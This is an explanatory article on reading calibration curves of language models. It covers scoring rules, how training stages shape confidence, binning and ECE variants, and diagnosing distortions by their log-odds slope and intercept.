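# Reading the shape of calibration curves to diagnose how a language model was trained

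## What a calibration curve shows, and the training stages behind it

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer a question and also give a probability that its answer is right. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right at every level of probability. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right. The concept comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain.

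Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 answers. If 55 of them are right, the model is overconfident on those answers by 15 percentage points, and if 85 are right, it is underconfident by the same amount. Calibration can only be judged over a collection of answers, because even a well-calibrated model should get about three in ten of its 70% answers wrong.

A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, repeats this comparison at every level of confidence. The analyst sorts the answers into bins by their probability, then plots that probability on the horizontal axis and the share that were right on the vertical axis. The 100 answers above become one point, at 0.70 across and 0.55 up. If a model is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language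 Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models and found an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time, so most of the answers on such a curve would fall in bins below the diagonal.

The usual one-number summary of a calibration curve is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence, of which 55 are right, and another 100 at 30%, of which 45 are right. Each bin is off by 15 points, so the ECE is 0.15, while average confidence and average accuracy are both 50%. A diagnosis has to start from the curve because it shows that the model is overconfident at 70% and underconfident at 30%, which neither the ECE nor the overall averages show.

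### Calibration and discrimination

In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. Her calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal, and her ECE is zero. But her forecasts give no information about tomorrow that isn't in an almanac. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe forecasts like these, which repeat the historical record, as "calibrated by construction".

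She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the days when it does rain. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (or that a rainy day has a higher probability of rain than a dry one). A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means none. She scores 0.5. A second forecaster who gives 70% before every rainy day and 60% before every dry one has an AUROC of 1 but is terribly calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it carries no information about calibration, as a group of meteorologists, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, points out in its guide to checking forecasts. The group adds that recalibration could improve a biased forecast that ranks well. It can't help the first forecaster, whose forecasts don't rank the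 days at all.

### Log-odds and proper scoring rules

Probabilities are an awkward scale for judging how far off a forecast is. The step from 50% to 60% looks much larger than the step from 99% to 99.9%, though the second cuts the expected errors tenfold. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, fix this by making the first step 0.41 and the second 2.31. The log-odds are 0 at 50%, 0.85 at 70%, 2.20 at 90%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. Below 50% they mirror these values with a negative sign, so 30% gives −0.85. On this scale, most distortions in a calibration curve become straight lines, so they can be described by a slope and an intercept.

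A scoring rule assigns a score to a reported probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if any other report lowers her expected score. For the two rules that matter most here, let q be the reported probability that an answer is right.

- The Brier score is a penalty of (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau.
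- The log score is a penalty of −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong.

One line of arithmetic shows why honesty is the best policy under the Brier score. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. In the opening example p is 0.55 and q is 0.70, so the model's expected penalty is 0.2475 + 0.0225 = 0.27, and reporting 55% would have avoided the 0.0225. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the same split for the log score. There the avoidable part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, which is also zero only when q = p. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, flip the sign and treat the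 score as a reward, so that honest reporting maximizes it. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes, where the Brier penalty never exceeds 1 but the log penalty grows without limit as q approaches certainty.

Some scoring rules sound just as reasonable but aren't proper. Under the linear score, a forecaster receives the probability she gave to whatever happened, which is q if the answer is right and 1 − q if it is wrong. With p at 0.55, an honest report of 55% earns 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505 on average, while a report of 100% earns 0.55. She should therefore claim certainty whenever she thinks an answer is more likely right than wrong.

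### Three kinds of confidence

A weather forecaster announces one number. A language model offers at least three candidates for "its" probability, and each has its own calibration curve.

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output layer gives to the answer itself. It is easiest to measure in multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. It is harder to measure in free text, because the model splits the probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

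Sampled confidence avoids this problem by running the model many times on the same question and counting how often it gives answers with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 responses per question and group the ones that agree, using a second language model when simple text matching isn't enough. They take the answer from the largest group and use that group's share of the 50 responses as the confidence.

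Stated confidence is a probability, such as "80%", that the model writes out when prompted for one. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, and it is the only one of the three that an ordinary user sees. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a hybrid measure, which averages over all ten possible digits for the first decimal of the stated confidence, weighted by their token probabilities.

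These numbers can differ widely, and even one of them can change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held every answer fixed and changed only the text before it, then measured the answer's token probability, averaged over its tokens so that length didn't count. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Mean confidence was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. The same model could therefore look underconfident or overconfident on the same answers, depending on the prompt. A calibration curve means little unless it comes with the kind of confidence measured and the prompt used.

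### What each training stage rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models go through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then instruction tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

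In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is the log score, which machine-learning researchers call cross-entropy loss, and it is applied trillions of times. The penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The resulting model is called a base model, though it may also have been trained on material chosen to teach particular skills. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, follow the main run with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning.

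Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still uses the log score as its next-token loss, but the model now trains on pairs of a prompt and a good response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study built on models from the same institute, defines the stage this way. The model now lowers its loss by matching the people or programs that wrote the examples, including how confident their writing sounds.

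Preference optimization trains a model toward the responses that judges prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Neither method's objective compares a probability with an outcome, and the truth of an answer affects training only to the extent that the judges notice it and care about it.

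Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check, for instance whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define the standard reward as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer gets the same reward whether the model was confident or guessing. "I don't know" receives 0, so even a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right has a higher expected reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, criticize the right-or-wrong grading of most benchmarks for the same reason.

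### From the objective to the shape of the curve

Comparing the scoring rules with the training stages suggests the hypothesis that training on a proper scoring rule should move the calibration curve toward the diagonal. Other objectives don't have this effect and may bend the curve in a recognizable direction. If so, the shape of the curve is evidence about how the model was trained.

Nakkiran and colleagues supply the argument for the first half. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a class of questions and right on 60% of them. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answer whenever it is about to be 70% confident. Going from 70% to 60% would lower the log loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would reduce the loss. The remaining step is to assume that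 training on cross-entropy finds improvements this easy. That assumption is plausible and fairly modest, since the model needn't be optimal in any other respect. But it covers only questions that resemble the training text, and only adjustments the model can learn to make.

For the second half, RLVR is the clearest case. A model that answers by sampling gives each possible answer some probability, and its expected reward on a question is the probability it gives to the right one. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model for making decisions, notes that this expected reward is highest when all the probability is on a single option. This is the linear score again, with the same incentive to turn 55% into 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts overconfidence. The problem comes from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. *SanSi* shows that subtracting the probability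 the model gave its answer from the reward makes the average training step follow the Brier score.

The prediction is much weaker for stated confidence. A reward based only on whether the answer is right does not depend on a "90%" written next to it, so it doesn't directly correct or inflate that number. Whether preference optimization raises or lowers stated confidence depends on the judges' preferences, which can't be derived from theory. Nakkiran and colleagues say they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but their theory does not rule it out. Inferring the training objective from a bent curve is even harder, because unfamiliar questions or a poorly suited prompt can also bend it.

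Outsiders have to attempt it anyway, since developers mostly don't publish the curves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) examined the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included calibration and the effect of RLHF on it, but the practice then lapsed. They describe the nine reports as an illustration rather than a survey. Still, difficulty is a poor excuse for the omission, because a calibration measure needs only a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide both.

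Readers also can't infer the missing figures from the accuracy tables. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a random guesser with suitably low confidence would get. Olmo 3 is one of the nine releases whose reports omit calibration, but Ettinger and colleagues have released the model from the end of each training stage, so anyone with enough computing power can plot the curves before and after each change of objective.

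## Drawing a curve that can be read

The shape of a calibration curve depends on which confidence the analyst records, which event that confidence refers to and how the analyst groups the answers. A poor choice can create a bend that looks like an effect of training, or hide a real effect.

### One kind of confidence per curve

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token-probability confidence on the same questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test. The main instruction-tuned models in the study answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their average token-probability confidence. An analyst who plotted only the token probabilities would see much less overconfidence.

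The prompt can even change which kind of confidence looks better calibrated. When Kim and Kang moved their fixed answers from the bare question to the original prompt, the kind with the lower ECE changed in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set. The move clearly affected the ECE comparison in 19 pairings for the tuned models but only 11 for their base versions. A comparison between a base model and its tuned successor may therefore partly measure how strongly the prompt affects each model.

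Another problem with curves of stated confidence is that some responses contain no usable number. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), gpt-4.1-mini gave a readable confidence on only 3 of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Dropping such responses can make a model look better than it is if it refuses mostly on hard questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead count each one as a random pick among the four options, at 25% confidence. That is fairer, but random picks at 25% lie on the diagonal by construction, so a reader needs to know how many there are.

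### The favoured answer can hide a one-sided bias

Most calibration curves for language models show the model's confidence in its most probable answer, an approach Michael and colleagues call peak scoring. On a yes/no question, that answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so the curve covers only the right half of the diagram. The alternative is to fix an event in advance, such as "the answer is yes", and plot its probability, which can range from 0% to 100%.

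The choice matters when a model leans toward one answer. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts about yes/no events, half at 80% and half at 20%. Of the 500 events at 80%, 355 happen (71%), and of the 500 at 20%, 65 happen (13%). The model overestimates the chance of "yes" at both levels, so both points on a curve of event probabilities fall below the diagonal.

To draw the favoured-answer curve, the analyst turns each 20% "yes" into an 80% "no". These "no" answers are right 435 times out of 500, or 87%. Together with the 355 correct "yes" answers, that makes 790 right out of 1,000. The curve is then a single point at 80% across and 79% up. The model looks almost perfectly calibrated because an error of 9 points and another of 7 in the opposite direction nearly cancel.

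They cancel only because the two groups are the same size. If nine-tenths of the forecasts were at 20%, the folded point would be at 85% and the model would look underconfident. If nine-tenths were at 80%, the folded point would be at 73% and the model would look overconfident. The model has the same bias in all three cases, and only the mix of questions differs.

Folding does no harm if the distortion is symmetrical. If events given a probability of 80% happened 70% of the time, and events given 20% happened 30% of the time, the favoured answer would be right 70% of the time in both groups. Folding is hard to avoid for open questions such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", which have no "yes" side. But detecting a one-sided bias requires questions with a fixed event and a plot of that event's probability.

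### Bins, round numbers and sampling error

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the two usual ways to form bins. Equal-width bins each cover an equally wide range of probability, such as 80% to 90%. They are easier to read, but some may be nearly empty. Equal-size (or equal-mass) bins each hold the same number of answers. This spreads the sampling error evenly, but where answers are scarce, one bin may cover a wide range of probabilities.

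Neither kind of bin suits stated confidence, because models tend to give round numbers. On Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy questions, 91% of the chat models' confidences were rounded, as were 61% of the reasoning models'. If a third of the answers have a stated confidence of 90%, equal-size bins must either split identical confidences arbitrarily or become unequal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, say such ties are the typical reason curves with equal-size bins remain unstable.

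With enough answers, the simplest remedy is to plot a separate point for each confidence level the model states. Michael and colleagues do this only for answers at exactly 100%, which get their own bin alongside ten equal-width bins. When a bin covers a range, its point should be at the average confidence of its answers. Suppose a bin from 80% to 90% contains only answers at 80%, and 80% of them are right. These answers are perfectly calibrated, but they would look overconfident by 5 points if plotted at the bin's midpoint, 85%.

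Every curve should have a histogram of the confidences under it to show which parts are based on many answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of probabilities, while nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers were near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Gemini's curve around 50% is therefore based on only a handful of answers.

A standard formula gives the number of answers each bin needs. If the true frequency of right answers is p, the share of right answers in a bin of n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of the time that share falls within 1.96 standard errors of p. When p is 80%, this range is about ±11 percentage points for a bin of 50 answers and ±4 points for a bin of 400. An apparent overconfidence of 8 points could plausibly be chance in the smaller bin but is strong evidence of overconfidence in the larger one.

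Many published tests are too small to show the shape of a calibration curve. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 200 questions and ten bins, an average of 20 questions per bin, which gives a range of about ±18 points at 80%. They ran every question three times, but a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so 600 responses carry less information than 600 different questions would. Their set is still large enough to reveal gross overconfidence.

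### Curves that choose their own bins

When there are few forecasts, the number of bins can drastically change how a curve looks. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams from the same data. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a modest fix called ECESweep, which keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

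Dimitriadis and colleagues go further with a method called CORP, which assumes only that events don't become less frequent as their stated probability rises. Fitting a curve under this constraint is called isotonic regression. Suppose a model gives ten answers at each of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and gets 5, 8, 7 and 9 of them right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% between the second and third groups, so the algorithm merges them into one group with 15 right out of 20. The fitted values become 50%, 75%, 75% and 90%. The algorithm keeps merging groups until no drops remain. The flat stretches of the finished curve are its bins, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them.

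In Niamey, the method merged all of one system's forecasts between about 40% and 81%, because it rained after 48% of them, with no upward trend as the forecast probability rose. The method can't show a real drop. If a model's "100%" answers were right less often than its "90%" answers, CORP would draw a flat line, so it helps to check the raw frequencies too.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a moving average. At each probability, the curve is a weighted average of all outcomes, with the most weight on those whose forecasts are close to that probability. Their main objection to ordinary ECE is that it can jump when forecasts barely change. Suppose a model gives 50% to every answer and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If the right answers rise to 50.1% and the wrong ones fall to 49.9%, a bin boundary at 50% makes the ECE jump to almost 0.5. SmoothECE,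 the average gap measured after smoothing, barely changes.

The method automatically sets the amount of smoothing roughly in proportion to the calibration error it computes. A badly calibrated model's curve therefore loses the most detail, which could include a dip confined to answers given with exactly 100% confidence. The diagram's line helpfully gets thicker where there are more forecasts, so it also serves as a histogram.

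Neither method removes sampling error, so a curve needs a band around it. A consistency band shows how far a perfectly calibrated model's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. To build one, the analyst keeps the stated probabilities and simulates the outcomes, so that an answer given at 80% has an 80% chance of being right. The analyst redraws the curve for each of many simulations, then shades the range that contains, say, the middle 90% of the curves at each probability. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) makes consistency bands its default because they show whether chance alone could explain the departure from the diagonal.

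A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve instead and shows which true curves are compatible with the data. It is the more useful of the two when the curve is clearly distorted but the shape of the distortion is disputed. Both bands assume that the answers are independent, so they are too narrow when the data include repeated runs of the same questions. A 90% band applies at each probability separately, so even if the model is calibrated, one in ten well-separated points should fall outside it on average. Several neighbouring points on the same side are better evidence of distortion, though they may still reflect the choice of questions rather than the training.

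### What a single ECE figure leaves out

Besides hiding the direction of the errors, ECE makes noise look like miscalibration, because chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. With 20 answers in each of ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.07. A reported 0.07 from a test of that size is therefore no evidence of a distortion, let alone of its cause.

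Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, address both problems. Let f be the stated probability of an event and C the true frequency of the event among forecasts at f. Let s be +1 if f is above one half and −1 if it is below, so that s marks the side the model favours. They split the average error E|f − C| into two parts:

CE⁺ = E[max(0, s(f − C))]

CE⁻ = E[max(0, s(C − f))]

The first part measures overconfidence in the favoured side, and the second measures underconfidence in it. "Overconfidence" here means a probability is too far from 50%. If events forecast at 30% happen 45% of the time, the forecasts were overconfident, because they put too much probability on the events not happening.

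The true frequency C is unknown, so Berta and colleagues estimate the two parts in steps. They divide the data into five portions and use four of them to fit a recalibration map, a function that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones. They then use the map only to classify each forecast in the fifth portion as too high or too low. A forecast classified as overconfident adds s(f − Y) to the first total, where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast classified as underconfident adds s(Y − f) to the second. They divide each total by the number of forecasts in the portion, and repeat the process with each of the other portions held out in turn. Because the classification doesn't use the outcomes being scored, luck cancels out on average. A wrong classification can only lower the expected result, so the method tends to understate the error.

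They tested the total on 176 two-class classifiers with simulated outcomes, for which they knew the true error. An ECE with 15 equal-width bins was too high in 88% of runs, compared with 27% for V-ECE. V-ECE's typical estimate was 84% of the true value. The classifiers were for tabular data rather than language models, and many were already well calibrated. The plain ECE was better for ranking models, because an overestimate that all the models share doesn't change their order. The evidence for the split comes from three artificial examples, and the split recovered the right direction in each.

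The table applies these measures to three invented models, each with half its forecasts at 80% and half at 20%. The third is the model that overrates "yes". The signed gap is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened.

| Events that happen at 80% / at 20% | Favoured answers right | ECE | Signed gap | CE⁺ | CE⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% (too extreme) | 70% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
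| 90% / 10% (too hedged) | 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 71% / 13% (too high throughout) | 79% | 0.08 | +0.08 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

The first two models have the same ECE but opposite faults. The split distinguishes them, but for the third model it shows a little overconfidence and a little underconfidence, which would also fit a model that is too extreme on some forecasts and too hedged on others. The signed gap shows the third model's bias only if the analyst computes it on events. Michael and colleagues and ffrench-Constant and colleagues compute it on the model's chosen answers, where it would be only 0.01. A curve of event probabilities shows the bias clearly, because both points lie below the diagonal.

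## Naming the distortion: too extreme, too hedged, or shifted to one side

The third model's bias is easier to see in log-odds. On that scale its forecasts of 80% and 20% are 1.39 and −1.39. The events happened 71% and 13% of the time, which is 0.90 and −1.90, so both forecasts were about 0.5 too high. One equation, the linear-in-log-odds model, describes all three models in the table:

log-odds(observed) = a × log-odds(stated) + b

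A perfectly calibrated model has slope a = 1 and intercept b = 0. The model that is too extreme has a slope of 0.61, and the one that is too hedged has a slope of 1.58, both with an intercept of 0. The model that overrates "yes" has a slope of 1.01 and an intercept of −0.50, so its distortion is almost entirely a shift.

For working by hand, it is easier to use odds, p/(1 − p), which turn 90% into 9 to 1. The equation then becomes

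observed odds = e^b × (stated odds)^a

so the slope raises the odds to a power and the intercept multiplies them.

With real data, the analyst can fit a and b without bins. A logistic regression treats each forecast as one data point with an outcome of 1 or 0, and finds the a and b that give the outcomes the best total log score. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to move them inward first, and the size of the move can change the result. Suppose a model states only 50% and 100%, and is right 50% of the time when it states 50% and 90% of the time when it states 100%. Moving the 100% to 99.9% gives a slope of 0.32, while moving it to 99% gives 0.48. If a model often claims certainty, its published slope is hard to interpret without knowing how far the analyst moved those forecasts.

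Both statisticians and psychologists have used this line. The statistician David Cox published *Two further applications of a model for binary regression* in 1958, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) still calls the line's two numbers the Cox intercept and slope. Psychologists, including Gonzalez and Wu in 1999, used it to describe how people distort probabilities when they choose between gambles. Turner and colleagues used it in 2014 to correct people's forecasts before combining them. The equation does not depend on where the probabilities come from, and *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) recommends it for both human and machine forecasts.

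### Too extreme: a slope below 1

With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, the observed odds are the square root of the stated odds, so stated and observed probabilities match only at 50%. A stated 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and the square root is 3 to 1, so the event happens 75% of the time. Events given a 99% probability happen about 91% of the time, and those given 10% happen 25% of the time.

On the plot, this looks like an inverse S. The curve climbs steeply from the bottom left corner, stays above the diagonal until they cross at 50%, then runs below it before climbing steeply to the top right corner. When the intercept is 0, the curve's steepness at 50% equals a, so a can be roughly estimated by eye. For example, if the curve rises half as fast as the diagonal there, a is about 0.5.

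People who are new to a task can have much lower slopes than this. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) asked 300 novices for the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. The average slope was between 0.28 and 0.29 in each of three groups, so a stated 90% corresponded to a true frequency of about 65%. One group then practised alongside an image classifier that gave cautious probabilities, and its slope rose to 0.55, at which a stated 90% corresponds to about 77%. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in all three groups, only three or four percentage points. The novices who practised with the classifier had learned to sound less certain, but there was little sign that they had learned which cells were hard to judge, so a change in slope is not evidence of a change in knowledge.

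### Too hedged: a slope above 1

With a slope of √3 (about 1.73), events given a probability of 70% happen 81% of the time, those given 90% happen 98% of the time, and those given 30% happen 19% of the time. The curve is S-shaped. It lies below the diagonal on the left, rises steeply through the middle and lies above the diagonal on the right. In a prediction market, where the price of a contract serves as the probability of an event, this shape means favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) fits the same regression to market trades and interprets a slope above 1 as prices squeezed toward 50%.

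The classifier used to teach the novices was itself too hedged because of how it was trained. Its developers had trained it to reproduce the average probabilities that skilled human annotators gave to each picture, after some correction. It learned a human level of certainty but was right about 94% of the time, so its probabilities were too close to 50% for its accuracy. The training target therefore explains which way the calibration curve bends. Such a curve is supposed to let people infer the target, but Hegeman and colleagues already knew it.

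### Shifted to one side: an intercept other than 0

With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5, the observed odds are 0.61 times the stated odds at every level. Stated probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% correspond to observed frequencies of 85%, 38% and 6%. The shift is constant in log-odds but not in percentage points, because the curve must still meet both corners. The curve therefore bows below the diagonal, with a gap of 12 points in the middle that shrinks toward the ends. A positive intercept makes it bow above the diagonal.

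In a tutorial on classifier calibration, Flach describes a shift to one side as overconfidence about one class and underconfidence about the other. Neither "overconfident" nor "underconfident" is therefore a good label for it when the event is something like "the answer is yes". But if the event is "the model's answer is right", a negative intercept means overconfidence across the whole range.

ADNEX, a medical model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, is a nearly pure example of a shift to one side. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluated it on 894 women and found a slope of 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval that included 1, and an intercept of 0.81. They describe the slope as the "width" of the probabilities and the intercept as their "height". ADNEX had about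 the right width, but its probabilities were too low. With an intercept of 0.81, the real odds of malignancy were about 2.25 times the stated odds, so a stated risk of 10% meant a real risk of about 20%. Surgeons often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery, so this kind of error can change a patient's treatment.

### When both numbers are off

If the slope a isn't 1, the curve crosses the diagonal where the log-odds equal b/(1 − a), where b is the intercept. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −0.5, the crossing is at log-odds of −1, or a probability of 27%. A stated 90% then corresponds to an observed frequency of 65%, and a stated 10% to 17%, so both forecasts look too extreme. But a stated 40% corresponds to 33%, so that forecast was too close to 50%. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too far from the crossing point, which is 50% only if the intercept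 is 0. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports both the slope and the intercept for this reason.

Published intercepts are also easy to misread because they can be computed in two ways. The regression above estimates a and b together. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance instead fixes the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, so the intercept measures whether the probabilities are too high or too low on average. Suppose half of a model's forecasts are at 90% and half at 80%, and the events happen 75% and 67% of the time, respectively. The joint fit gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, which an analyst would report as pure over-extremity. Fixing the slope at 1 gives an intercept of −0.87, which an analyst would report as a large one-sided bias.

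*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes a positive intercept as overconfidence, while Van Calster and colleagues describe it as underestimation. The equation supports the second interpretation, because when the slope is 1, a positive intercept b puts the observed frequency above the stated probability. The notation also varies, with *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* using a for the intercept and b for the slope.

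If a model's stated confidences hardly vary, no choice of convention can separate the slope from the intercept. For a model that states 90% for every answer and is right 60% of the time, a slope of 1 with an intercept of −1.79 fits as well as a slope of 0.18 with an intercept of 0, because the data are a single point and any number of lines pass through it. Many language models bunch their stated confidence near the top of the scale, so an analyst should look at the histogram of confidences before trusting the fitted slope or intercept.

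It is also hard to tell an inverse S from a downward bow when a curve for yes/no questions plots only the answer the model favours, because both shapes lie below the diagonal above 50%. They differ clearly only near 50%, where the inverse S returns to the diagonal and the bow is almost at its farthest from it.

### What a low slope means in medicine

Medical statisticians routinely treat a low slope as a sign of likely overfitting. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample as if they were real patterns. If, by chance, most of the smokers in a small sample had the disease, the model gives smoking too much weight, and its predictions for new patients spread too widely. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe the result as risk estimates that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients, which corresponds to a slope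 below 1.

*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) describes a way to measure how much overfitting to expect from a training sample of a given size. The procedure fits the same kind of model to many samples of that size, checks each fitted model on a very large dataset, and averages the calibration slopes. When the size of a training set is known, the theory therefore predicts both that the slope should fall and by how much.

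The diagnosis is less certain for a single model in practical use. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries and found slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37, which it calls "consistent with overfitting". With a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of zero, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to an actual risk of 69%. But the first model's slope varied so much between countries that its expected range in a new country was 0.45 to 1.25. Overfitting can't explain that variation, because the model was the same everywhere, so differences in the patients or the data must also have affected the slope.

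The intercept can be just as misleading about its cause. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a model for coronary artery disease that was developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Other things being equal, a model used where disease is more common should give risks that are too low. In Innsbruck the risks were too high, with an intercept of −1.04, and too extreme, with a slope of 0.63. These numbers describe the distortion accurately, but the most obvious explanation for the intercept, that disease was less common in Innsbruck, would have been wrong.

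### Two shapes that the line misses

A slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 don't guarantee a good curve, according to the same paper. These two numbers describe only a straight line, so they can miss bends in the curve that average out.

The line fits exactly under a fairly specific condition. If the stated log-odds follow a bell curve among the events that happened, and another bell curve of the same width among the events that didn't, the relationship is a straight line. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, start from a different assumption. They let the stated probabilities in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of shapes between 0 and 1. With p as the stated probability, this leads to a curve with three numbers:

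log-odds(observed) = a₁ ln p − a₂ ln(1 − p) + c

When a₁ and a₂ are equal, the formula reduces to the log-odds line, with c as the intercept. When they differ, the two ends of the curve bend differently. Near 0%, ln(1 − p) is almost zero, so a₁ controls the bend. Near 100%, ln p is almost zero, so a₂ controls it.

For example, let a₁ be 1, a₂ be 0.5 and c be 0.35, which leaves 50% unchanged. Events the model gives a 1% chance then happen 1.4% of the time, and those it gives 10% happen 13% of the time, so the low end is nearly right. At the high end, events given 90% happen 80% of the time and those given 99% happen 93% of the time, so the model's 99% forecasts fail seven times as often as they should. A fitted log-odds line would spread this error over both ends, making the distortion look like moderate over-extremity plus a shift.

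The other shape is a step. Nearly all the confidences are close to 0% or 100%, and the exact value within each cluster carries no information. Suppose a model spreads its forecasts evenly over 0.01%, 1%, 99% and 99.99%, and the events happen 15% of the time at each of the two low values and 85% of the time at each of the two high ones. An ordinary plot has points only at its far left and far right. If the analyst plots log-odds on both axes, the points form a low flat stretch, a jump and a high flat stretch.

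The regression still fits a line to these data, with a slope of 0.24 and an intercept of 0. On that line, events forecast at 99% happen 75% of the time and events forecast at 99.99% happen 90% of the time, but the actual rate is 85% for both. The slope also depends heavily on how extreme the stated probabilities are, even though the outcomes are the same whether the model states 99.99% or 99.9999%. A step is better described by the share of forecasts in each cluster and how often the events in each cluster happen.

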